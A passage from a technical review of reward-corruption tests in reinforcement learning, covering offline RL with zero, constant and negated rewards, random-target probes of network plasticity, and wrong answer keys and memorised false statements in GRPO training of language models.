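Zhang and colleagues also warn that Thrower scores are not comparable across values of $p_{\text{rand}}$, because the multipliers change even a random policy's return. Returns in Thrower are negative, so more randomisation can make an unchanged policy score higher. A policy with an original return of −100 that ignores the multipliers would average −50 at $p_{\text{rand}} = 0.5$ and 0 at $p_{\text{rand}} = 1$. One remedy is to compare each score with those of a random policy and a near-optimal policy under the same multipliers. The maze study avoided part of the problem by rescaling every level to the same maximum.

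### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards and can't try actions for itself. On many standard datasets, the agent behaves well almost regardless of the rewards, which limits what a flipping test can show. The setting otherwise suits such a test, because the flips persist once the experimenter has relabelled the rewards, and poor exploration can't keep the agent from finding them.

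In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in datasets from the popular benchmark D4RL with zero or with the dataset's average reward. The table shows some of their results with the algorithm AWR, averaged over three runs. Hopper is a one-legged robot and halfcheetah a two-legged one, and both should run forward as fast as possible. In maze2d, a ball has to reach a goal. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent.

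| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

AWR imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If all rewards are zero, no action turns out better than another, so AWR just copies the data. Copying is enough when the recorded behaviour is already right. In the maze recordings, however, a ball travels to random places, so the agent needs a reward to know where to stop.

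The Cartpole flaw probably also explains why zero and constant rewards led to different results in hopper. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a positive constant rewards it for staying up. On data from random play, the learner scored 130 with the constant reward, about the same as the 123 it scored with the true reward, and 29 with zero rewards.

### The survival instinct

Some agents trained without a useful reward do much better than their data, which copying can't explain. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found many such agents in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using the true rewards and three wrong versions: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each recorded step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Reversing every sign is a flip with p = 1. The random version is milder than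 choosing each reward's sign by coin toss, since none of its rewards are negative.

The table shows average scores over ten runs of the ATAC algorithm, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium-replay" data come from many stages of an agent's training, and "medium-expert" data mix two levels of skill.

| Dataset | Recorded data | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
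|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, agents trained with each of the three wrong rewards outperformed those trained with the true one, even when the wrong reward penalised running forward. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm combined with a helpful bias in the data.

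Pessimism means assuming the worst about whatever the data don't cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a pessimistic algorithm that values an action by adding the estimated reward to the expected value of what follows, then subtracting a penalty that is larger where the estimate is less certain. An offline agent can't collect new data to check its estimates, so the penalty keeps it close to what the data cover. An agent that collects its own data might instead add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration.

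A simplified calculation shows how this can outweigh a reversed reward. Suppose that the hopper loses 1 point for every step it stays upright and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying up forever loses a discounted total of 100 points. If the hopper falls after 50 steps, it has lost only 39.5 points, but it has entered a situation that the data don't cover. Suppose the agent assigns a value of −200 to anything beyond the data, the lowest that Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC would allow here. Discounted over 50 steps, this adds a loss of 121, for a total of 160.5, so the agent chooses to stay up.

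Li and colleagues prove a general version. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0,$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ is the expected discounted sum of the wrong rewards $\tilde r$ under policy $\pi$. The cost $c$ is 1 for any state and action outside the data and 0 otherwise, so the constraint tells the agent never to leave the data. If every good solution to this problem also earns a high *true* return, the agent will do well whatever the wrong rewards are.

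Whether that holds depends on how the data were collected. In hopper-medium, the recordings stop when the robot falls, so longer recordings have higher scores and the surest way to stay within the data is to keep running. Expert data contain little except good behaviour. But halfcheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, and the medium-expert set contains both slow and fast runs, so an agent can stay within the data while running badly. Wrong rewards roughly halved the score on that set. The varied behaviour in hopper-medium-replay also made the reward matter more.

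The same effect appeared in robot-arm tasks. In a peg-insertion task, copying succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with negated ones. But for these tasks Li and colleagues had marked success as the end of an episode, so the algorithm was trained as if the agent could stay at the goal forever. They note that data from the unmodified environment, where all recordings are equally long, would not generally have this bias.

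Two other choices helped the wrong-reward agents. Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from the hopper data, since an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling. Removing the falls doesn't explain the result on its own, as ATAC with true rewards and no falls scored 88.1 on hopper-medium. They also chose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward by comparing true scores in trial runs, so their method used a little information about the true reward. Not all algorithms behave this way. On walker2d-medium, a similar dataset for a two-legged walker, CQL fell from 81.4 with true rewards to 2.0 with zero rewards.

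### The constant-reward check

Before drawing conclusions from a flipping test on a fixed dataset, a tester should train the same algorithm on the same data with zero rewards and with a constant reward. A run with negated rewards is also useful. If these agents do as well as one trained on the true rewards, good behaviour after training on randomly flipped rewards doesn't show that the agent has learned the original rule.

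Shin and colleagues turned the check into a number. Let $T$ be the score with true rewards, and let $B$ and $W$ be the best and worst of three scores: constant reward, zero reward and random play. Then

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(T-B,\,0)}{T-W} \times 100\%.$$

This is 86% for maze2d-medium, from (134.6 − 44.8)/(134.6 − 30.5), and 0% for hopper-medium. They set a threshold of 20% for datasets suitable for studying reward learning.

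Li and colleagues instead take the worst result with a wrong reward and divide the best achievable score by the gap between the two. With 100 as the best score, hopper-medium gets 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, and halfcheetah-medium-expert gets 1.7. A high number means even the most harmful of the three wrong rewards did little damage.

The two studies got different results on hopper-medium-replay. AWR scored slightly higher with a constant reward than with the true one (1,127 against 1,046), whereas ATAC lost between 24% and 53% of its score with the wrong rewards, probably because it made better use of the true reward. A tester therefore has to run the check with the algorithm under test and can't rely on a published list of suitable datasets.

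Later researchers have adopted the check. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs Li and colleagues' three wrong rewards on each of its datasets, because a dataset where they still produce good policies is unsuitable for testing learned rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several ways to learn a reward from preferences. The methods differed in how well they predicted those preferences, but across 12 D4RL tasks they all led to similar policies, about as good as or slightly worse than those trained on true rewards. The learned rewards may all have been good enough, or the reward may hardly matter in these tasks. Zero-reward runs on the same tasks can help to distinguish the two explanations.

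Insensitivity to rewards can be an advantage for someone who wants a working agent. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) notes that giving unlabelled data a reward of zero can work surprisingly well. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), an agent learned from recorded data and patients' preferences to control blood sugar. The experimenters reversed the preference rewards for different shares of the data, and performance deteriorated significantly only when all of them were reversed. An agent guided mainly by these rewards should have started to do the opposite of what patients wanted once more than half were reversed. The study suggests pessimism as a possible reason.

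Pessimism can also hide memorisation. Suppose a maze dataset comes from skilled players who almost never touch bombs. If the experimenter turns some bombs into rewards, a pessimistic agent will still avoid them because hardly any recorded move leads to one, even if the agent has stored every reward in the dataset. The tester should therefore count how often the reversed objects occur in the data before concluding from a low score that the agent failed to memorise the rewards.

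The constant-reward check is just as useful for agents that collect their own data. It would have ruled out Cartpole immediately, because Cartpole's true reward is already constant.

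## Random targets as a test of whether an agent can still learn

Experimenters can use random targets to test whether an agent's network can still learn. They copy the network at several points in training and measure how well each copy fits new random targets. If later copies do worse, the network has lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things.

An agent needs plasticity because the predictions it has to make keep changing. Many agents use a network to predict future reward, and train it partly on its own predictions. When such an agent finds a coin at the end of a corridor, it has to raise its prediction for the last square, then for the one before it, and so on back to the entrance. Whenever it finds a better way to play, many of its predictions have to change again.

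### The first tests on Atari agents

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN and two of its successors on five Atari games for 50 million frames. They saved the network and the agent's recent experience every million frames, then tested each saved copy in four steps:

1. They gave a second network random weights and left it untrained. Its outputs served as the targets.
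2. They drew game states from the agent's stored experience.
3. They trained the saved copy to reproduce the second network's outputs on those states, for a fixed number of updates (10,000 according to the appendix, 50,000 according to the main text).
4. They recorded the error that remained.

They repeated this with ten sets of targets for each of five runs of every agent. They call the average remaining error the target-fitting capacity:

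$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\left(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is a random target function, $x$ is a game state, and $g_{\theta'}$ is the copied network after training on $f$. Confusingly, a higher $C$ means the network is worse at fitting new targets. In most of the games, $C$ rose during training, but only modestly.

The agent's own targets would have been a poor choice for this test. In a game where the agent has not yet found any reward, those targets are all zero, so a network that can only output zero fits them perfectly even though it can't learn anything else.

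Lyle and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits with up to 30 sets of random targets, one after another. Small networks fitted each new set less well than the last, while the largest, with around a million parameters, got better at fitting new sets. This was also true when the targets had no pattern and the networks had to memorise them.

### Image classification as a game

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, turned image classification into reinforcement learning. The agent sees an image from MNIST (the handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 and chooses one of ten actions. The game has three versions:

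- With true labels, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its action matches the image's class. The next image is random.
- With random labels, each image has an arbitrary label that stays fixed, and the agent gets the reward for matching it.
- With sparse rewards, only a correct answer in the last of the ten classes pays. A correct answer leads to the next class, and a wrong one to a random class.

Every 5,000 training steps, the experimenters paused the game and drew ten new target functions. They trained a copy of the network on each function for 2,000 steps, recorded the final loss, and resumed the game from the saved weights. The probe therefore had no effect on the agent's training. The targets were

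$$g(x) = a + \sin\left(10^5 f(x)\right),$$

where $f$ is a network with random weights and $a$ is the average prediction of the network under test. A random network tends to give similar images similar outputs, which is a pattern that another network could learn. Multiplying by 100,000 destroys it. Two outputs that differ by 0.00003 end up 3 radians apart, almost half a cycle of the sine. The same image still always has the same target, so the network can memorise it.

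Plasticity is then a baseline loss minus the average final loss. The baseline can be the loss from always predicting the average target, here a loss of about 0.5. If an early copy ends with a loss of 0.1 and a later one with 0.3, plasticity has fallen from about 0.4 to 0.2.

The random labels and the random targets have different purposes. The agent has to learn the labels by trying actions and seeing the rewards, much as in a reward-flipping test, whereas in the probe the network gets the target for each image directly.

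Networks lost plasticity even in these simple games. Wider networks lost less, but a network that filled a GPU's memory still lost some. Later copies mostly learned the probe's targets more slowly rather than getting stuck, so allowing more than 2,000 training steps might have narrowed the difference.

Lyle and colleagues also tested popular explanations for plasticity loss on 128 agents. Large weights were associated with greater plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images but slightly less on MNIST images. The number of inactive units and two measures of the network's internal variety were associated with more plasticity loss in some games and less in others, so none of these quantities can explain the loss alone. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) used randomly labelled MNIST images and reached a similar conclusion about earlier explanations.

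In one experiment, a network had to memorise random labels for 5,000 MNIST images, then new labels for the same images, and so on. The default settings of Adam, a standard optimiser, soon caused most of the network's units to stop responding, and it failed on labels that a fresh network could learn perfectly.

Adam divides a running average of recent gradients (the corrections to the weights) by an estimate of their usual size. By default, the average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the estimate roughly the last 1,000. Gradients are tiny once the network has memorised its labels, and they jump when the labels change. If a gradient jumps from nearly 0 to 1 and stays there, the update ten steps later is about 6.5 times its normal size. Basing the estimate on fewer steps and adding a small constant to it prevented the collapse.

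### Why exploration plays no part

The experimenter supplies a target for every state in the probe, so a low score comes from the network, the optimiser or too little training. In a reward-flipping test, it can also come from poor exploration. The probe essentially measures the network's effective capacity when training starts from its current weights rather than from a fresh initialisation.

But the probe can't measure what an agent can memorise through rewards, because that also depends on which actions the agent tries. A network that has lost plasticity may still retain thousands of flips it memorised earlier.

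Exploration can also affect the network before the probe begins. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the amount of randomness in an agent's actions significantly affected how much plasticity it lost when trained with PPO, a common algorithm. Exploration also determines which states the probe can use.

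Some researchers use an agent's performance on its task, rather than a probe, as a sign of its plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) does this because nobody has identified the underlying cause of plasticity loss. But performance also depends on exploration, so poor performance doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has lost plasticity. The probe avoids this ambiguity.

### Later versions of the probe

The 2023 probe may penalise a trained network for having more to unlearn, because the probe's targets all lie within 1 of the network's average prediction. If the network's predictions have a standard deviation of 10, its initial squared error is about 100.5, and 100 of that comes from the differences between its predictions. A fresh network that predicts nearly the same value for every input starts at about 0.5.

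Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a random offset to each of the network's own predictions. The initial loss is then always about 0.5, and the score is the fraction of it that training removes:

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

A fall in loss from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a score of 0.8. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) first subtracts from both values the lowest loss that the network could reach with any weights. If that lowest loss is 0.05, the network has removed 0.40 of a possible 0.45, or 89%. This distinguishes a network that has lost plasticity from one that was always too small, although the lowest possible loss is usually unknown.

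*Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) uses a probe that requires no training. The probe feeds the network artificial images of random rectangles and circles, draws labels from the network's own predicted probabilities, and measures the squared size of the gradient, which indicates how much one small update would improve the fit. Cheng proves that, for small updates, this measurement gives a lower limit on how many different labellings the network can move towards.

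Other researchers train a network on one random labelling after another and track its training accuracy. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) uses 1,200 images and 100 tasks, and *SingularClip* (2026) uses up to 16,384 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 possible labels.

As with reward flips, it matters whether each class or each image gets its own random draw. *SingularClip* describes random-label tasks as solvable by keeping the network's features and rearranging its last layer. That works if all the images in a class change label together. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* treats that design as a separate test. If each image's label is drawn independently from ten, two images that shared a label in one task will have different labels in the next 90% of the time, so rearranging the last layer is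 not enough.

### Whether random targets predict useful learning

Fitting random targets is memorisation, but an agent mostly needs to learn things that follow a pattern. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that researchers use "plasticity" for both abilities. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) calls the relationship between the two unsettled, because a network may still fit new training data without doing better on unseen cases.

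Bordne and Biedenkapp compared plasticity with final returns in three simulated robot tasks, with different amounts of noise in the robots' sensors. In the four-legged running task, agents that kept more plasticity tended to get higher returns, and most agents that did no better than acting at random had lost almost all of their plasticity. For a two-legged walker, the relationship was weakly negative. With a humanoid, agents often failed under heavy noise after losing only a little plasticity.

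Even the result for the four-legged robot doesn't prove that lost plasticity caused the failures. In the noisiest version, the standard agent's predictions of future reward grew out of control, which could have damaged both its plasticity and its returns.

Cheng trained a network on 3,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of ImageNet photograph apart. After Cheng removed the general downward trend, Cheng's measure had a correlation of 0.089 with accuracy on the next ten tasks. This was the best of the five measures compared, but it accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation. The measure also helped a little in choosing which saved copy of a forecasting network to train on new data. The copies with the highest scores had an average error of 0.1937, compared with 0.1952 for those with the lowest validation loss. Choosing by short trials on the new data worked better,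 with an error of 0.1918.

Random labels can make plasticity loss look much worse than it is on useful tasks. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a four-layer network on randomly labelled MNIST images, and its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 relabellings. The same type of network lost only about 10% of its test accuracy when they kept the true labels and rearranged the images' pixels for each of 100 tasks. They suspect that abrupt changes are part of the problem. When they faded from the old random labels to the new ones in small steps, the network kept most of its ability to learn.

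Their language experiments support using random targets as a test. A small part of the language model T5 gradually lost the ability to learn both random strings and a cipher with a real rule. Two of the remedies they tried worked well on both tasks and two others failed on both, so results on the random strings correctly predicted which remedies would help with the cipher.

Attempts to preserve plasticity in Atari agents have also had mixed results. In 2022, Lyle and colleagues added a penalty that keeps some of the network's outputs close to their initial values. The penalty raised the average score over 57 games, with a large gain in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. However, it slowed learning in games such as Asteroids. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues found that layer normalisation, which keeps the signals within a network on a similar scale, reduced plasticity loss in the image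 games and raised scores across Atari, but they could not definitively attribute the higher scores to plasticity.

### Language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) also test a copy of the model and then discard it, but they use a useful task instead of random targets. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting the word-embedding table) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its predictions improved.

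For larger models, the first few cycles made Vietnamese easier to learn, because some of what they had learned carried over. Every model eventually got worse at learning it. The decline began after about

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a start at around 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation from much smaller models. The changes were also small. Even the largest model's improvement before the decline was only a little over 1.5%.

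Abrupt switches between languages can't be the whole cause, since the three smallest models tested on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined. Old optimiser settings can't explain the decline in the main experiment either, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser before each language.

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) tested whether earlier rewards affect later learning. Two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, played a game in which they gave two answers, each A or B. One copy got a reward 90% of the time when it answered B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The other copy got the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered.

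After 64 updates, Schulz reset the optimiser and trained both copies on a new game with different symbols, using each of the four possible answer sequences as the target in a separate run. Schulz calculated the expected reward directly from the model's probabilities, so learning did not depend on exploration. The targets were arbitrary, but each contained only two bits of information.

The copies whose rewards had followed their answers improved more in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 percentage points of expected reward. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as those with unrelated rewards, so those rewards did little harm, at least over 64 updates. The successful copies had also practised different answers, which could explain part of their advantage. In a second experiment, Schulz trained both copies on identical answers, and the copies whose rewards matched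 the answers still learned the next task faster.

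## Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning of language models

The closest counterpart of a persistent flip in language model training is a wrong answer key. The experimenter replaces some of the reference answers to a set of mathematics problems with wrong ones. If the right answer to a problem is 12 but the key lists 18, the model earns the reward by answering 18 every time the problem comes up.

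A wrong key is harder to fit than a flipped reward. If the experimenter flipped the rewards for this problem, any answer except 12 would earn the reward, so the model would only have to remember to get this problem wrong. With the wrong key, only 18 earns the reward, and the model has to find it among all the numbers it could write.

### Answers the model never tries

GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

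$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If none of the model's eight rollouts ends in 18, the model learns nothing from the problem on that visit under GRPO, just as when a problem is too hard. An answer that the model gives with probability 0.001 has a $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, chance of appearing in at least one of eight rollouts. Over 15 visits, the chance is still only about 11%.

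GRPO strongly reinforces a rare answer when it appears and matches the key. With eight rollouts, a single success gets an advantage of 2.65, whereas four successes get an advantage of 1 each. A model may therefore quickly learn a wrong answer from the key if it occasionally produces that answer, but it can't learn one that it never produces.

Yang and colleagues call a wrong label inactive if the model has no chance of producing it, and active if it has some chance. But a model that samples its words gives almost any answer some probability, so the difference is one of degree. In practice, a wrong label is active if the model is likely to produce it within the number of rollouts that training allows.

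They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 800 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem. Between 10% and 90% of the problems had wrong answer keys. For inactive noise, the wrong key was a string the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they took wrong answers from the model's rollouts during training. The table shows average test scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7 on the other three.

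| Wrong keys | Inactive: mathematics | Inactive: other | Active: mathematics | Active: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 60.9 | 38.2 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 58.0 | 37.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 54.7 | 35.0 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 51.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 |

Inactive wrong keys mostly waste rollouts. When 90% of the keys were wrong in this way, only 80 problems still had a usable key, but the model scored far better than before training. Active wrong keys did more harm at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. Cutting the usable problems from 720 to 560 lowered the mathematics score by 5.8 points, but cutting them from 400 to 80 didn't lower it at all, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

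These scores don't measure memorisation, because they all come from new problems. The active keys may also have changed during training. Yang and colleagues built them from the model's current mistakes and do not say whether a problem had the same wrong key when it came up again. If the key changed each time, training reinforced whatever mistake the model had just made.

One objection to choosing active keys in advance is that it is impractical. If 400 problems have wrong keys and the model gives each wrong answer half the time, the chance that all 400 wrong answers appear during one pass is 21%. But a memorisation test doesn't need them all to appear in the same pass. On average, fewer than two would be missing, and the model could produce those on the next pass.

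### Right answers come first

Yang and colleagues also tracked the model's most common answer to each training problem when half the keys were wrong. Early in training, this answer became correct more often at a similar pace whether the key was right or wrong. With active noise, accuracy rose above 60% and then levelled off. Later, accuracy was lower on problems with wrong keys than on those with right ones.

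Arpit and colleagues found that image networks trained on partly random labels also learned general patterns before they memorised the noise. In the language model, the early progress was visible even on the mislabelled cases. Yang and colleagues explain that all problems share the same weights, so an update that improves the model's algebra on a problem with a right key also makes the right answer more likely on a similar problem with a wrong key.

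They prove a version of this for the early phase of training. Right answers gain on wrong ones as long as the share of wrong keys is below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}.$$

$G_c$ is the average size of the advantages on problems with right keys, $G_n$ is the same average for problems with wrong keys, and $\gamma$ measures how much an update on a problem with a right key helps with problems that have wrong keys. If the advantages are equally large and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the threshold is one third. The proof assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong one, so it doesn't cover problems on which the model usually makes the same mistake.

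A method for repairing the keys gives further evidence that the model had not simply stored the wrong ones. It replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer keeps its lead over time and its share of the rollouts is growing. With 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers it selected were right, across problems with right and wrong keys, and the average mathematics score rose from 35.5 to 41.9. However, the method selects problems where the model has become consistent, so these results are weaker evidence about the others.

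### Whether Llama memorised its wrong keys

Rahman and colleagues chose their wrong answer keys before training and did not change them, so a model could memorise them. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and algorithmic puzzles. Each model first attempted every problem 16 times, and its training set included only the problems it solved between 1 and 15 times.

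The experimenters then picked a share of the problems at random, from none to 90%. For each of these, they sampled 96 answers from the model and used the most common wrong answer as the key. Training took 496 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. In a set of 2,048 problems, each one came up about 15 times, and the model attempted it about 124 times.

Most models did about as well on test problems with up to 30% wrong keys as with clean keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys, but got worse on the puzzles from 50% onwards. Llama models got worse in mathematics and science from 50% onwards. In most cases the training reward fell as the share of wrong keys rose, except for Llama in mathematics, where it stayed steady. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama memorised the wrong answers.

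The choice of wrong answers weakens that conclusion. The model was already giving these answers, so they were neither random nor hard to find. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and a model answers 12 in 25% of its attempts and 18 in 35%. Its average reward starts at 0.25 with the right key and at 0.35 with a wrong key that lists 18. It can increase its reward under the wrong key just by answering 18 more often.

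Anyone with access to the untrained model could work out the wrong answers by sampling, so the model only has to memorise which problems have wrong keys. If half of them do, this takes 1 bit per problem, or about 2,000 bits for the whole set. If 90% do, it takes 0.47 bits per problem, or about 960 bits. If every key were wrong, there would be nothing to memorise, because the rule "give your most common mistake" would fit every problem.

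We can also calculate how much reward a model could earn without memorising anything. Suppose that it can't tell which problems have wrong keys and gives the right answer with probability $x$ and its most common mistake with probability $y$. If a share $c$ of the keys is wrong, its average reward is

$$(1-c)\,x + c\,y.$$

Since $x$ and $y$ add up to at most 1, this can't exceed the larger of $c$ and $1-c$. If 90% of the keys are wrong, a model could earn up to 0.9 without remembering individual problems. If 50% are wrong, it could earn at most 0.5 that way, so a training reward well above 0.5 would be strong evidence of memorisation. Similar rewards at every level of corruption are not enough to show memorisation, because a model with $x = y = 0.45$ would earn 0.45 at every level without remembering any keys.

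The training reward that Rahman and colleagues track is an average over all problems. Reporting it separately for problems with right and wrong keys would show directly how many wrong keys the model had fitted. The falling test scores don't show whether the model memorised those keys, because scores could also fall if it had learned a general habit of making its most common mistakes. Checking whether the trained model makes those mistakes more often on new problems would help distinguish the two explanations.

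Other experiments in the same study do suggest that Llama is prone to memorising. Trained on just eight mathematics problems with right keys, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. By then its score on MATH-500, a standard test, had risen by 10.8 points, while Qwen's had risen by 29.7. A second language model judged whether the reasoning in each rollout supported the final answer. Llama's correct answers had much less support than Qwen's, as one would expect from a model that remembers an answer and adds reasoning to go with it.

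Those runs had no wrong keys, so they are only indirect evidence, but they show how much a small training set helps with exploration. With eight problems, Llama made about 3,500 attempts at each one in the first 55 steps. An answer with a probability of 0.001 per attempt has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in 3,500 attempts, compared with 12% in the 124 attempts per problem that the large set allows.

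Memory size doesn't explain why Llama did worse than Qwen. Rahman and colleagues took the base version of the same three-billion-parameter Llama and trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on solutions with written-out reasoning. After reinforcement learning with 70% of the answer keys wrong, this model improved on test problems, while the standard Llama did not. The two networks were the same size, but the earlier training had made this one better at mathematics.

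### Wrong keys that turn out to be right

An experimenter also has to check that the wrong keys really are wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined an earlier study's dataset, in which every answer was supposed to be incorrect. Eight of 20 randomly sampled answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer because it was in a different format.

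They used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists using a program, and had GPT-5 look for matches the program had missed. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers, it scored 9 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on right answers. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box.

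Rahman and colleagues' keys may have the same problem. For each wrong key, they used the most common answer that the checking program rejected, which could easily be a right answer in an unusual format. If this happened often, fewer keys were wrong than stated, and Qwen may be less tolerant of wrong keys than the result at 70% suggests.

Zhu and Kang also tried random keys, using a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as the answer to each problem. These keys did more damage than keys taken from the model's own mistakes, and test scores fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below those of the untrained model. This is surprising at first, because a model will rarely give the chosen number as its answer, and Yang and colleagues found that keys the model almost never produces do little harm.

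Occasional chance matches are a plausible explanation for the collapse. If the model matches a random key once in a thousand attempts, 1,000 problems with 16 rollouts each produce about 16 matches. Each is usually the only match in its group, which gives it an advantage of 3.9. These few rollouts, which all end in a number unrelated to the problem, then provide all the training signal. Yang and colleagues' strings were probably too unlikely for the model to match even occasionally. Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate five times as high, which may have made a collapse more likely.

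Wrong keys also occur by accident. In a random sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of database questions with expert-written queries, Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples scored 5 to 12 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. These errors are persistent, so a model could memorise them, but they also follow human habits, which a model might learn too.

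### False statements in successful rollouts

Reinforcement learning can also make a model learn things that the answer key doesn't cover. Suppose a model is asked to name the world's highest mountain. It first writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then corrects itself and answers "Mount Everest". The answer is right, so GRPO reinforces the whole rollout, including the sentence about Arizona.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models remember false statements from reasoning that reached the right answer. They trained six open models with GRPO for one pass through 3,609 knowledge questions. For each question with both right and wrong rollouts, they picked a rollout with the right final answer and extracted a false statement from its reasoning. They made that statement one of four options in a multiple-choice question,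 which they gave to copies of the model saved before and after the update that used the rollout.

After the update, models picked the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The probability that a model would write the false statement also jumped right after the update, so the effect doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format.

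Scores for statements that the model retracted later in the same rollout were almost the same as for those it did not retract, differing by at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect was stronger for statements from harder questions. This is consistent with GRPO, which gives a lone success in a group a much larger advantage than one of many successes. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the effect by only about half a point, and the models retained the statements after a second pass.

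The increase of 4.83 points is modest, but most statements received only one update. The model came up with these claims itself, so it may already have been inclined to believe them, and they are no more random than Rahman and colleagues' wrong keys. The comparison with outside questions also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the model practised only the training questions. False statements from *failed* rollouts on the same questions would be a better comparison, since GRPO makes those rollouts less likely.

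The result suggests that a model trained on wrong answer keys may memorise more than the answers. If it reaches 18 through a mistaken formula and earns the reward, GRPO reinforces the formula along with the number. The model could then make errors by applying the memorised formula to new problems, and those errors would account for the drop in test scores.

### Flips that do not last

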